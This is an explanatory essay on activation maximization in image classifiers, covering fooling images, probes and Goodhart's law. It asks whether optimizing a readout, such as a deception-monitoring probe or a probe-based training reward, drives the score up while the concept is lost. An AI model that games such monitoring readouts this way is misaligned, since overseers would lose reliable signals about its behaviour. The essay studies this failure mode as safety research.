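# Activation maximization and whether maximizing a feature leaves its concept behind

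## What is activation maximization, and what argument rests on it?

Activation maximization is a method for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher chooses one part of a trained network, often a single neuron, and uses a computer to search for the input that activates that part most strongly. If the network processes images, the result is an image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and many papers now call it feature visualization. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune trace the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. They had to search by trial and error, whereas a researcher with an artificial network can calculate which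 change to the image will raise the response.

The resulting pictures also figure in an argument about AI safety. A search that maximizes only the activation usually produces noise or a strange texture, rather than a clear example of what makes the neuron respond in photographs. Some AI safety writers warn that an AI maximizing an internal measure of "human flourishing" might similarly bring about something nobody would recognize as flourishing. Other writers think the comparison with pictures fails. The dispute depends on a few technical terms, most of which can be explained with one image classifier.

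### The parts of an image classifier

ResNet50 is a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, 117 of them breeds of dog. Its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, come from training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Each picture enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 224 by 224 grid.

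A neuron in such a network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and, in most layers, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that picture. Each layer of neurons works on the output of earlier layers. These networks also repeat each neuron, with identical weights, at many positions across the picture, and researchers call the set of copies a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article whose method many later researchers adopted, maximized channels in most of its examples.

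The last layer produces 1,000 class scores, or logits, one for each category. A formula named the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A category's probability can rise without any increase in its logit if the other logits fall. For example, if three categories have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.67. Lowering the other two logits to −5 raises that probability above 0.99, while the first logit stays at 2. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximize logits rather than probabilities for this reason. *Feature Visualization* also reports better images from logits, but leaves open whether this is because probabilities can be raised by lowering the other logits, or because the softmax just makes optimization harder.

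We can measure combinations of neurons as well as single ones. If z is the list of activations in one layer and v is a list of weights of the same length, the sum of their products, v·z, combines many neurons into one number. Such a weighted combination is called a direction, and a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Some combinations behave as expected. In *Feature Visualization*, for example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often seem meaningful too, though less often than single neurons do.

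A probe is a direction that researchers find by training. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on ResNet50 for 148 concepts such as building, dog and car. For each concept, they took 50 photographs that contained it and 50 that did not, recorded the activations z in a late layer, and fitted weights v and an offset b to make v·z + b positive for the first group and negative for the second. On photographs not used for fitting, the probes were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

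Neuron activations, class scores and probe outputs are all readouts, meaning numbers taken from a network to measure how strongly a concept is present. Of these, probes on language models matter most for safety, since developers increasingly use them to monitor for toxicity, falsehood or deception. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a probe's score indicates whether the model encodes a concept but not how it does so.

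A probe can also score well on photographs partly by detecting a concept's usual surroundings, such as the grass around horses or the roads under cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this by collecting photographs that a concept's probe had wrongly flagged as containing the concept, then training a second probe on them in place of real examples. The second "horse" probe, for instance, was trained without any photographs of horses. Across the 148 concepts, these second probes still reached 74% accuracy. A probe's accuracy measures its performance on natural data, meaning inputs of the kind the network was trained on or would ordinarily receive.

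### The search, step by step

Let a(x) stand for the activation that picture x produces. Activation maximization is the attempt to find

x* = argmax_x a(x)

that is, the picture x*, out of all possible pictures, for which a is largest. Nobody can try them all, so the usual method is gradient ascent, which improves one picture a little at a time:

1. Start from a picture x_0 made of random pixel values, which looks like static.
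2. Run it through the network and note the activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the picture. This is a list of 150,528 numbers in the case of ResNet50, one for every colour value, and each gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value alone went up slightly.
4. Add a small multiple ε of the gradient to the picture, so that x_{t+1} = x_t + ε ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t.
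5. Go back to step 2 with the changed picture. Stop when the activation passes some chosen level, or after a fixed number of rounds. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000.

For example, suppose a picture has only two pixels and the activation is a = 3x₁ − x₂. With both pixels at 0.5, the activation is 1. The gradient is (3, −1), so a step with ε = 0.1 brightens the first pixel to 0.8, darkens the second to 0.4, and raises the activation to 2. In a real network the gradient changes with the picture, so each round has to recompute it.

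Activation maximization uses almost the same procedure as training a network, except that each small step changes the picture instead of the network's weights, which stay fixed.

Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, which may not be the global maximum x* that the formula defines. It stops improving at any picture that no small change makes better, even if a very different picture would score higher. The starting point seems to matter less than one might expect, however, since Nguyen and colleagues note that searches from different random pictures often converge on similar results.

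Their demonstration uses CaffeNet, a version of the AlexNet classifier, and maximizes its class score for "bell pepper". The search starts from static and ends with a different kind of static, full of fine high-frequency patterns. The final picture gets a very high bell pepper score and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees nothing recognizable in it.

A picture like that is an adversarial example: an input built so that a network gives an answer which a person looking at it would call plainly wrong. The more familiar kind starts from a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues cite a picture of a school bus that, after slight changes, a network labelled "ostrich". The two kinds look very different to a person, since one is a perfectly good bus and the other is rubbish, but the same climb along the gradient can produce both. (Some authors keep the term for altered photographs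 and call the rubbish kind "fooling examples". The wider sense is more useful here.)

It is easy to tell when the image that maximizes a class score is wrong, because the class has a name. A neuron in the middle of the network has no label, so we can call an odd-looking image wrong only by comparing it with what the neuron responds to in photographs, which a person has to work out first.

Most published pictures come from a modified search that includes a prior, meaning a constraint or model that favours inputs resembling natural data. The search then maximizes a(x) − R(x), where R is a penalty on unnatural pictures. *SALVE* (2025), a typical recent case, maximizes a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. The search again starts from random noise, but it subtracts penalties for large pixel values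 and for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also transforms the picture at random in every round, so that only patterns that survive the transformations can build up. Adding a prior changes the goal from finding the highest-scoring picture to finding one that scores well and is also reasonably natural. How natural depends on the weight the researcher gives to R.

### Picking photographs instead

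A simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations, often the top nine. This is the same maximization over a much smaller set, because x ranges over a collection D instead of every possible picture. ImageNet has a little over a million training photographs, while the number of distinct pictures that fit in ResNet50's input, at 256 levels per colour value, has more than 362,000 digits. The highest activation over all possible pictures can't be lower than the highest among the photographs, and it may be far higher.

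Each method has limitations. A photograph contains many things, so it can be unclear which of them activates the unit. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be responsible. The top nine photographs may also show just one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical problem with choosing photographs by a cut-off. When high activations are rare, most of the photographs above the cut-off are only just above it, so moving it slightly can change much of the selection and make the unit appear to mean something else.

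Optimization avoids some of this because it can build a picture with the bird and no branch. *Feature Visualization* says this helps separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. But optimization generally produces one extreme picture, while a collection of photographs shows the full range of activations from weak to strong. The formula alone also doesn't require that picture to resemble the photographs.

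The two methods sometimes agree. For the car probe in ResNet50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found roads, buildings and vegetation in the photographs that scored highest, and road segments and vegetation in the images they optimized. They used random rotation, scaling and cropping as a prior. They write that without it, the search often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples.

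### The argument

With these terms the safety argument is short:

1. On natural data, a readout tracks a concept.
2. The input that maximizes the readout is not a clear case of the concept.
3. So one should expect a process that maximizes the readout to leave the concept behind.

Let r(x) be the readout and c(x) the degree to which an informed person would judge the concept to be present in x. The first premise is that r and c rise and fall together over ordinary inputs. The second is that c is low at x*, the input where r is highest. Both can be true because the first premise covers only ordinary inputs, and x* may be far from any of them.

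Many kinds of measures have this problem. An infant's weight is a fair guide to its health over the ordinary range, but the heaviest possible infant would not be the healthiest. The general name for the problem is Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it to control an outcome. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Extremal Goodhart fits best here, because it describes a measure that tracks its target over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. How far into the extremes a process goes depends on its optimization pressure, which is how hard it pushes the score above what typical inputs or behaviour would give. A thousand rounds of gradient ascent on every pixel apply far more pressure than choosing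 the best of nine photographs.

To get from pictures to AI, the argument replaces the picture with a plan, an action or a piece of text. It replaces the bell pepper score with a readout of something people care about, such as honesty or human flourishing, and gradient ascent on pixels with an AI searching among plans or a training process that adjusts a model until its outputs score well. The argument therefore assumes, though the short version doesn't say so, that these substitutes behave like the originals in three ways. The process must have roughly the same freedom to reach strange inputs, it must optimize about as hard, and the readout must stay fixed meanwhile, as CaffeNet's weights did. Much of the disagreement between AI safety writers is about this assumption.

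People also draw conclusions of different strengths from the argument. The weakest is that a high reading does not guarantee the concept, meaning that some input x has high r(x) and low c(x). One case establishes this for a given readout if the reading is at least as high as genuine examples usually get and people agree that the concept is absent. Such a case would not show how often people would encounter inputs like that by accident, or how hard it would be to find one by searching. A developer who relies on a deception probe would also want a case for that probe, not just one for a bell pepper readout.

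A stronger conclusion is that the input with the highest reading is usually not an example of the concept. Because this is a claim about frequency, the evidence must cover many readouts in many networks. The searches must get close to the true maximum, because we learn little about x* from a search that got stuck early. They must also avoid a strong prior, or the images will partly show what the prior favours. Finally, there must be an independent reason to think that the readout measured the concept. If a car probe also partly measured roads, a maximum full of road accurately shows what the probe measured.

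It can be hard to judge whether an optimized picture has left the concept behind. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) worked with a network that predicts brain activity from video. Their readout was its prediction for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. A portrait photograph scored 0.080, while their optimized picture, made with a mild prior, scored 0.343, roughly four times as much. The optimized picture has recognizable eyes, a nose and a mouth, under an overlay of pink and teal texture that no face has. Whether it has left the concept behind depends on how clear a "clear case" must be, and researchers have to set that standard before they look at the results.

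The strongest conclusion is that an AI that optimizes the readout, through its actions or through training, will produce something other than the concept. This does not follow from the claim about maxima, because the optimization may stop, or run out of options, long before it gets near x*. It could also be true if that claim were false. Even if the highest-scoring input were a perfect example of the concept, a process that climbed only part of the way could settle on a high-scoring fake. Both of the stronger conclusions imply the mildest one.

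Pictures alone cannot support a claim about processes such as training and planning. The natural place to look for evidence is training that uses a readout as its reward, which people now do deliberately. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes training a language model to produce outputs that probes score as factually correct. A test of the strongest conclusion would use a similar set-up, gradually increase the optimization pressure, and check the concept at each stage independently of the probe, for example by having people verify the claims. If the probe's score kept rising while the share of true claims fell, the readout would have stopped tracking the concept during training. The equivalent test for planning needs a system that chooses among actions by a readout of their predicted results, with enough options that some score high without having the concept.

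## What do inputs look like when only the activation is optimized?

The earliest pictures from activation maximization were not noise. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) studied small networks trained on unlabeled images. Some were trained on 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, others on 100,000 patches of photographs measuring 12 by 12 pixels. The search started from random pixels and followed the gradient upward until the activation had nearly stopped rising.

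Erhan and colleagues restricted only the picture's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). After every step, they rescaled the picture so that its norm matched the average for the training images. Some such limit is necessary because a first-layer unit adds up weighted pixels, so multiplying every pixel by ten would multiply the sum by ten. Individual pixels could still take values that no real image has. When the researchers tried forbidding this for the digits, the pictures got worse.

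Maximizing some third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes resembling rough digits, while maximizing units in the photograph networks produced gratings and corners. For a given unit, nine random starts mostly led to the same picture, which tended not to activate other units strongly.

The pictures still didn't look like training data. The deep belief network, one of the two network types, can also generate images when a researcher holds one unit at 1 and samples inputs that go with it. Those samples looked like whole digits, while the maximized pictures looked more like pieces of digits. Erhan and colleagues thought the pieces might represent the unit more accurately, because other units contribute the rest of each sampled digit. So a maximized picture can look unlike any typical example just because the unit detects only part of one.

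The method began to fail on larger images. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer converged on one picture. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked before only because digits and tiny patches are simple data.

### Full-size photographs

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They started from a blank image and searched for the picture I that maximizes

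S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the logit for class c and the second term penalizes large pixel values. That penalty is a weak prior, so these pictures don't come from the activation alone. They contain recognizable bits of the class, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with several copies in one frame. Maximizing the class's probability instead of its logit gave less distinct pictures.

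In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from real photographs and asked a different question. Given a photograph x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network give that label:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the network's choice of label. They couldn't solve this exactly, so they used an optimizer that trades the size of the change against the network's error on the label l. This worked on every image they tried, in every network. AlexNet labeled every photograph in one set altered for it as "ostrich", although a person can hardly tell them from the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

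The direction of a change to the input matters much more than its size. Distortions averaging 0.058 in size made one small digit classifier misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

Szegedy and colleagues also sorted real photographs by how strongly they activated parts of AlexNet. The top photographs for a single neuron had obvious things in common, as did those for a random direction. So the network gave sensible results on photographs even though it gave absurd ones on pictures almost indistinguishable from them.

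### Static and patterns that score above 99%

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested whether the strange pictures were due to gradient ascent, which can exploit details of the network that a search without gradients would miss. Their evolutionary search used only the network's output. It stored the best picture found so far for each class. In every round it picked a stored picture, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. The new picture replaced the stored one for any class in which it scored higher. The score was the softmax probability, which they call confidence.

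Nguyen and colleagues represented pictures in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own numbers, which start out random and mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Because the CPPN builds the colour from functions such as sines and Gaussians, its pictures tend to have symmetry and repetition. Evolution alters this network, so one mutation can change the whole picture. CPPNs can produce recognizable pictures. Users of the website Picbreeder had evolved some by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for those pictures was often related to the names the users had given them. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their own pictures would be recognizable too.

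In fewer than 50 generations, the direct encoding produced unreadable static that LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate under 1%, classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The CPPN pictures did equally well and were no more readable, though they shared some features with the digits. Pictures for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and pictures for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half.

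ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, the median confidence across AlexNet's 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. CPPN pictures reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly, so the typical CPPN picture got about as high a reading as a correctly classified photograph. If we accept the researchers' judgement, made by eye, that the pictures are unrecognizable, this is enough to support the mildest conclusion of the safety argument, that a high reading doesn't guarantee the concept is present.

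Many of the ImageNet pictures make some sense once you know the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A few, including the bagel, the strawberry and the computer keyboard, resemble their class. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been adding to the score.

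Gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, produced mostly unrecognizable pictures that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. These looked different from both kinds of evolved picture, which suggests that there are many separate ways to get a high score.

All these figures are probabilities, which also depend on the other classes' logits. Evolution did worst on dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageNet has so many breeds that a picture has to score high for "Japanese spaniel" without also scoring high for "Blenheim spaniel". Alternatively, the network may have been harder to fool about dogs and cats because it had seen more of them in training. Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, so a search that reaches 99.99% has almost nothing left to gain, whether the picture shows static or a perfect spaniel. The experiment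 shows that unrecognizable pictures can score near the maximum, but it doesn't rule out recognizable pictures scoring just as high.

### Retraining, and newer networks

Training a network to recognize fooling images did not stop evolution from producing new ones. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to LeNet's training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network, evolved new fooling images against it, and repeated the process until they had fifteen networks. By the end, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images, and newly evolved ones still reached a median confidence of 99.15%.

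Training a new ImageNet AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images as an extra class lowered its median confidence on new CPPN pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network may mostly have learned to recognize CPPN pictures. It also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, which are made with CPPNs too, into the "fooling" class, though it had not been trained on any like them.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these experiments on AlexNet and on two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The last is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They also added a simpler search, SPOOF, which begins with a black picture and changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, keeping the change if the target class's probability rises. With about 50,000 tries per class for each method, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was:

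| Network | Direct encoding | CPPN encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.91% | 99.15% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.51% | 81.82% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.49% | 92.41% | 99.61% |

For AlexNet, with the original budget of about 8,000 tries per class, Gupta and colleagues got a median of 25.89% for the direct encoding, close to the 21.59% from 2014. With roughly six times as many tries and a larger population, the median rose above 99%. AlexNet had seemed to resist static only because the first search was too short, so we should be careful with any claim that a readout holds up under optimization.

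SPOOF's images are especially hard to defend as examples of any concept. They are coloured dots scattered on black, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed in the median image.

Retraining helped less than it had in 2014, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, while Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new one. The CPPN search still reached a median of 84% on AlexNet. Retraining made a big difference only for ResNet-50 against the direct encoding, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. Even then, SPOOF reached 99.72% on a retrained ResNet-50 when given three times its earlier budget.

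### Concepts that are not classes

Training directly shapes a class score, but most readouts that matter for safety are of other kinds. Another kind of readout defines the concept in words. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, so any phrase can serve as a readout. Freiberger (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found single pictures that get very high scores for many unrelated phrases at once, though people find them unrecognizable or unrelated to the text. One picture can't be a clear case of many unrelated things, so at least most of those scores must be wrong. Pictures optimized for a few captions also scored well on many other captions with related meanings.

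Maximizing neurons inside a network gives much the same result. *Feature Visualization* reports that plain optimization of neurons in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gives noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns even with a carefully tuned step size. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) describes high-frequency artifacts and no consistent global structure. The problem also appears in diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses four techniques to suppress high-frequency noise when it maximizes their channels or sparse autoencoder features, even though its search adjusts a compressed version of the picture instead of the pixels.

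For concept directions, the evidence comes from the ResNet50 probes for things like cars and horses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues wanted pictures whose activations z line up with a probe's direction v, so their starting point was to maximize

(z·v) / ‖z‖

Dividing by ‖z‖, the overall size of the activations, means that a picture can't score highly just by making the whole layer respond more strongly. The relative sizes of the activations have to match the probe. The high-frequency artifacts still often appeared. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report this only as a general observation, so it is weaker evidence than the counts over 1,000 classes, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to single neurons or to the labels a network was trained on.

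### Noise, fragments and near-copies

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe optimized pictures as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs without global structure. These hacks and the altered photographs fail in different ways, and only some of them show a maximum that has nothing to do with the concept, although people often cite them all as proof of that.

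Inputs that look like noise are the clearest case of a maximized feature leaving its concept behind. A person can't find a bell pepper in the static that CaffeNet classifies as one, or a recognizable object in SPOOF's scattered dots. But looking like noise doesn't prove that the concept is entirely absent. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long enough search tends to bring out some of what the neuron really detects, underneath the high-frequency patterns that dominate the picture. The search can add both because both raise the activation.

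Fragments and textures, such as the orange and blue of the "starfish" and the fox ears, do share something with the concept, even when they make a poor picture of it. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues show that with simple priors, the bell pepper search produces several pieces of pepper scattered around the picture. They suggest that the network may have learned local clues, such as shiny green skin, and wonder whether it learned the shape of a whole pepper. Zhu and Cangelosi, who also constrained the search, got clusters of ladybirds and butterflies from a small classifier called MobileNet.

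A near-copy looks natural but completely lacks the concept that the network reports. A school bus labelled "ostrich", for example, has no feathers or long neck. Of the three, the near-copy looks the most alarming but provides the least evidence about maxima. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would flip the label, not for the highest ostrich score, and a picture can get the label without scoring as high as real ostriches do. Their result does show that errors lie very close to ordinary photographs, so a process wouldn't have to go to any extreme to run into them.

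The kind of image produced depends on more than the network. Optimization on versions of AlexNet has produced static when it started from random pixels, patterned fragments when CPPNs generated the images, and altered photographs that the network misclassified as ostriches.

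## Why is the maximum so far from natural examples?

A readout can be accurate on almost every natural input and still reach its highest value on an input where the concept is weak. Even a readout that only adds two numbers can do this, so the cause need not be a badly trained network or an especially clever search.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, u and v. The concept is u, so a large u is a strong case of it, and v is irrelevant. On natural data both average zero and vary independently, u with a variance of 1 and v with a variance of 0.01. Their standard deviations are therefore 1 and 0.1. The readout is

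s = u + 3v

On natural data, s has variance 1 + 9 × 0.01 = 1.09 and covariance 1 with u, so its correlation with u is 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. This readout would therefore do well in a test on natural data.

Now look for the input with the highest reading. As Erhan and colleagues did with their pictures, we have to limit the input's size, so we fix its length R, with u² + v² = R². For a given length, s is highest when the input points the same way as the weights (1, 3):

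(u, v) = R(1, 3)/√10 ≈ (0.32R, 0.95R)

This input scores √10 R, or about 3.16R, while a pure concept input, (R, 0), scores R. Of the maximizer's squared length, 10% lies along u and 90% along v.

With R = 1, the maximizer has u = 0.32 and v = 0.95. This u is a weak case of the concept by natural standards, and this v is 9.5 standard deviations from the average, so no realistic collection of natural data would contain it. If both coordinates follow a normal distribution, natural inputs with the same score of 3.16 have an average u of 2.90 and an average v of 0.09. Photographs picked for a high score would therefore be strong cases of the concept, unlike an optimized input with the same score.

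The correlation is high because v hardly varies, contributing only 0.09 of the 1.09 variance in s. But the gradient of s is (1, 3) everywhere, however little v usually varies, so every step of gradient ascent raises v three times as much as u. A prior that penalized unusual values of v would move the maximum back towards u. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a linear classifier has adversarial examples when there is a large angle between its weights and the true ones. Here the angle between (1, 3) and (1, 0) is about 72 degrees, despite the correlation of 0.96.

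The maximizer still contains the concept. At R = 10, u is 3.2, which would be exceptionally strong in natural data, but v is 95 standard deviations from its mean. Whether the input still counts as an example of the concept depends on whether such an extreme v keeps whoever is judging from accepting it as one.

A weight of 3 on something irrelevant might be easy to spot, but it doesn't have to sit in one place. Suppose v summarizes 10,000 separate coordinates, x₁ to x₁₀₀₀₀, which vary independently with a variance of 0.01 each. Give each of them a weight of 0.03. Then

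0.03(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀) = 3v, where v = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀)/100

Dividing by 100, the square root of 10,000, keeps the variance of v at 0.01, so the rest of the calculation is unchanged. The biggest weight in the readout is now the 1 on u, and all the others are 33 times smaller. In the maximizer with R = 1, each x is about 0.0095, less than a tenth of its standard deviation. No single weight or coordinate looks wrong, and the only odd thing is that 10,000 coordinates are all shifted in the same direction.

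Fine detail in photographs behaves rather like v. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the picture. Patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next are therefore weak in the data, and a readout can give them substantial weight without losing much accuracy. This helps explain why so many maximized pictures look like static.

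### Which type of Goodhart's law is this?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the four types of Goodhart's law in terms of a goal and a metric that stands in for it. In the example, the goal is u and the metric is s.

Regressional Goodhart happens when the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. In the example, picking natural inputs is enough to cause this. Those that score 3 have an average u of 2.75, so the concept falls about 8% short of the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that how bad it gets depends on how often large errors occur.

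Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal Goodhart, the failure at extreme values. In "model insufficiency", the relationship was only an approximation that left out something that was small in the observed range. In a "change in regime", the relationship is different at extreme values. For example, an instrument may read too low when the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for.

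The fixed-length search is an example of extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency. Treating s as a measure of u leaves out 3v, which is small on natural data but dominates at the maximum. The regime doesn't change, because s = u + 3v holds everywhere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart.

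Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, such as when a teacher changes students' grades. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this type for interventions, as opposed to selection from a set of possibilities. The maximizer is by definition the best of all inputs of length R, so "extremal" seems the better label for activation maximization. One could also call it causal, because the search sets v directly, and I wouldn't put much weight on the distinction.

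Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals, such as someone who alters a school bus to make a network answer "ostrich". The example has no such agent.

### Where training leaves the score free

Real networks could acquire weights like those on v in several ways. Researchers have proposed most of these causes to explain adversarial examples, but still disagree about which matter most. The answer affects the safety argument, because some causes suggest that the network never learned the concept, while others suggest only that the readout fails away from natural data.

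The simplest cause is that training provides no information about directions in which the data never vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this. In their two-layer networks, each training step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by adding multiples of training inputs. If some coordinate is zero in every training input, the weight on it keeps its random starting value forever. More generally, suppose that the data leave ℓ of the d input dimensions unused, and that k of the network's m neurons are active for a given input. Then the part of the gradient that lies in the unused dimensions very probably has a length of at least

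√(kℓ / 2md)

That is about 0.35 when half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are unused, no matter how much data the network trains on. Under somewhat stronger conditions, Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small change in the unused dimensions can flip the network's answer, and that the same change works for many inputs.

Photographs use every dimension, but most of them only slightly. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per picture, yet 98 directions account for 90% of its variance. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, so it is only suggestive for deep ones, but it shows how a network can respond strongly to something it has learned nothing about. Adding a penalty on large weights during training reduced the effect.

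Scores are also unconstrained far from the data. Most image networks use ReLUs, neurons that replace negative totals with zero, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that if you keep scaling an input up, a single linear formula eventually applies. The gaps between logits then usually grow with distance, and the softmax turns large gaps into near-certainty. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed that such networks almost always give high-confidence answers far from the data. Pixel values have limits, so a picture can't go infinitely far, but Hein and colleagues also found a training method for images that greatly lowered confidence away from the data without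 harming test error. Two networks can therefore do equally well on natural pictures but behave very differently elsewhere, so a silly answer far from the data is poor evidence that a network hasn't learned the concept.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how widely the high-scoring pictures are spread. They started from random static and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and calculated the participation ratio of the resulting pictures,

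(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the pictures along one independent direction. The ratio roughly counts the directions that vary substantially. For the natural data in the two-coordinate example it is only 1.02, because v barely counts. The confident pictures had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. In ImageNet-sized pictures, the figures were over 130,000 and about 20.

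These numbers need some care, because the searches began with static that already varied in every direction, and if each search moved only a short way, the results would keep nearly all of that variation. Salvatore and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, the search did not have to go far from random static to reach a picture that the network classified with high confidence. It is therefore unsurprising that a search starting from static usually ends close to it, since it finds high scores long before it gets near a photograph.

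The results were much the same for CLIP's scores of how well a picture matches a text. A photograph that fits a simple phrase typically scores about 0.3. Searches for high-scoring pictures produced noise that scored at least 0.6, and the pictures for "a photo of a bedroom" varied about as much as those for a string of gibberish.

### Telling classes apart

A classifier's job is to tell classes apart, which doesn't require knowing whether a picture is likely to exist. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. For a picture x and a class c,

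p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / Σ_k p(x | k) p(k)

Here p(x | c) is how likely the picture x is among pictures of class c. Suppose some static is extremely unlikely as a picture of a bell pepper, but a thousand times less likely as a picture of any other class. If the classes are equally common and not too numerous, even a perfect classifier should then label the static "bell pepper" with high confidence, because the formula compares only the available classes, which don't include "none of these".

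Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested how much this forced choice matters. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit classifier and counted an error whenever it gave some digit a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35%. When the network instead scored each digit separately, so that it could reject all ten, the rate dropped to 68%. The forced choice therefore explains only part of the problem.

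Learning what images look like isn't enough by itself to keep a classifier from being fooled. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a kind of generative model that can also classify digits. It misclassified only 0.88% of normal digits, but 97.5% of digits altered to fool it. Altered digits are a different test from noise, and Goodfellow and colleagues allow that another sort of generative training might work.

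A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near particular points in the space of pictures, did better. It made no errors on the noise, and when it misclassified altered digits, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 1.2%. However, RBF networks generalize poorly to new examples. Their confidence falls off in every direction from a few points, whereas an ordinary classifier can recognize a wide range of pictures because it responds to anything on the right side of a boundary.

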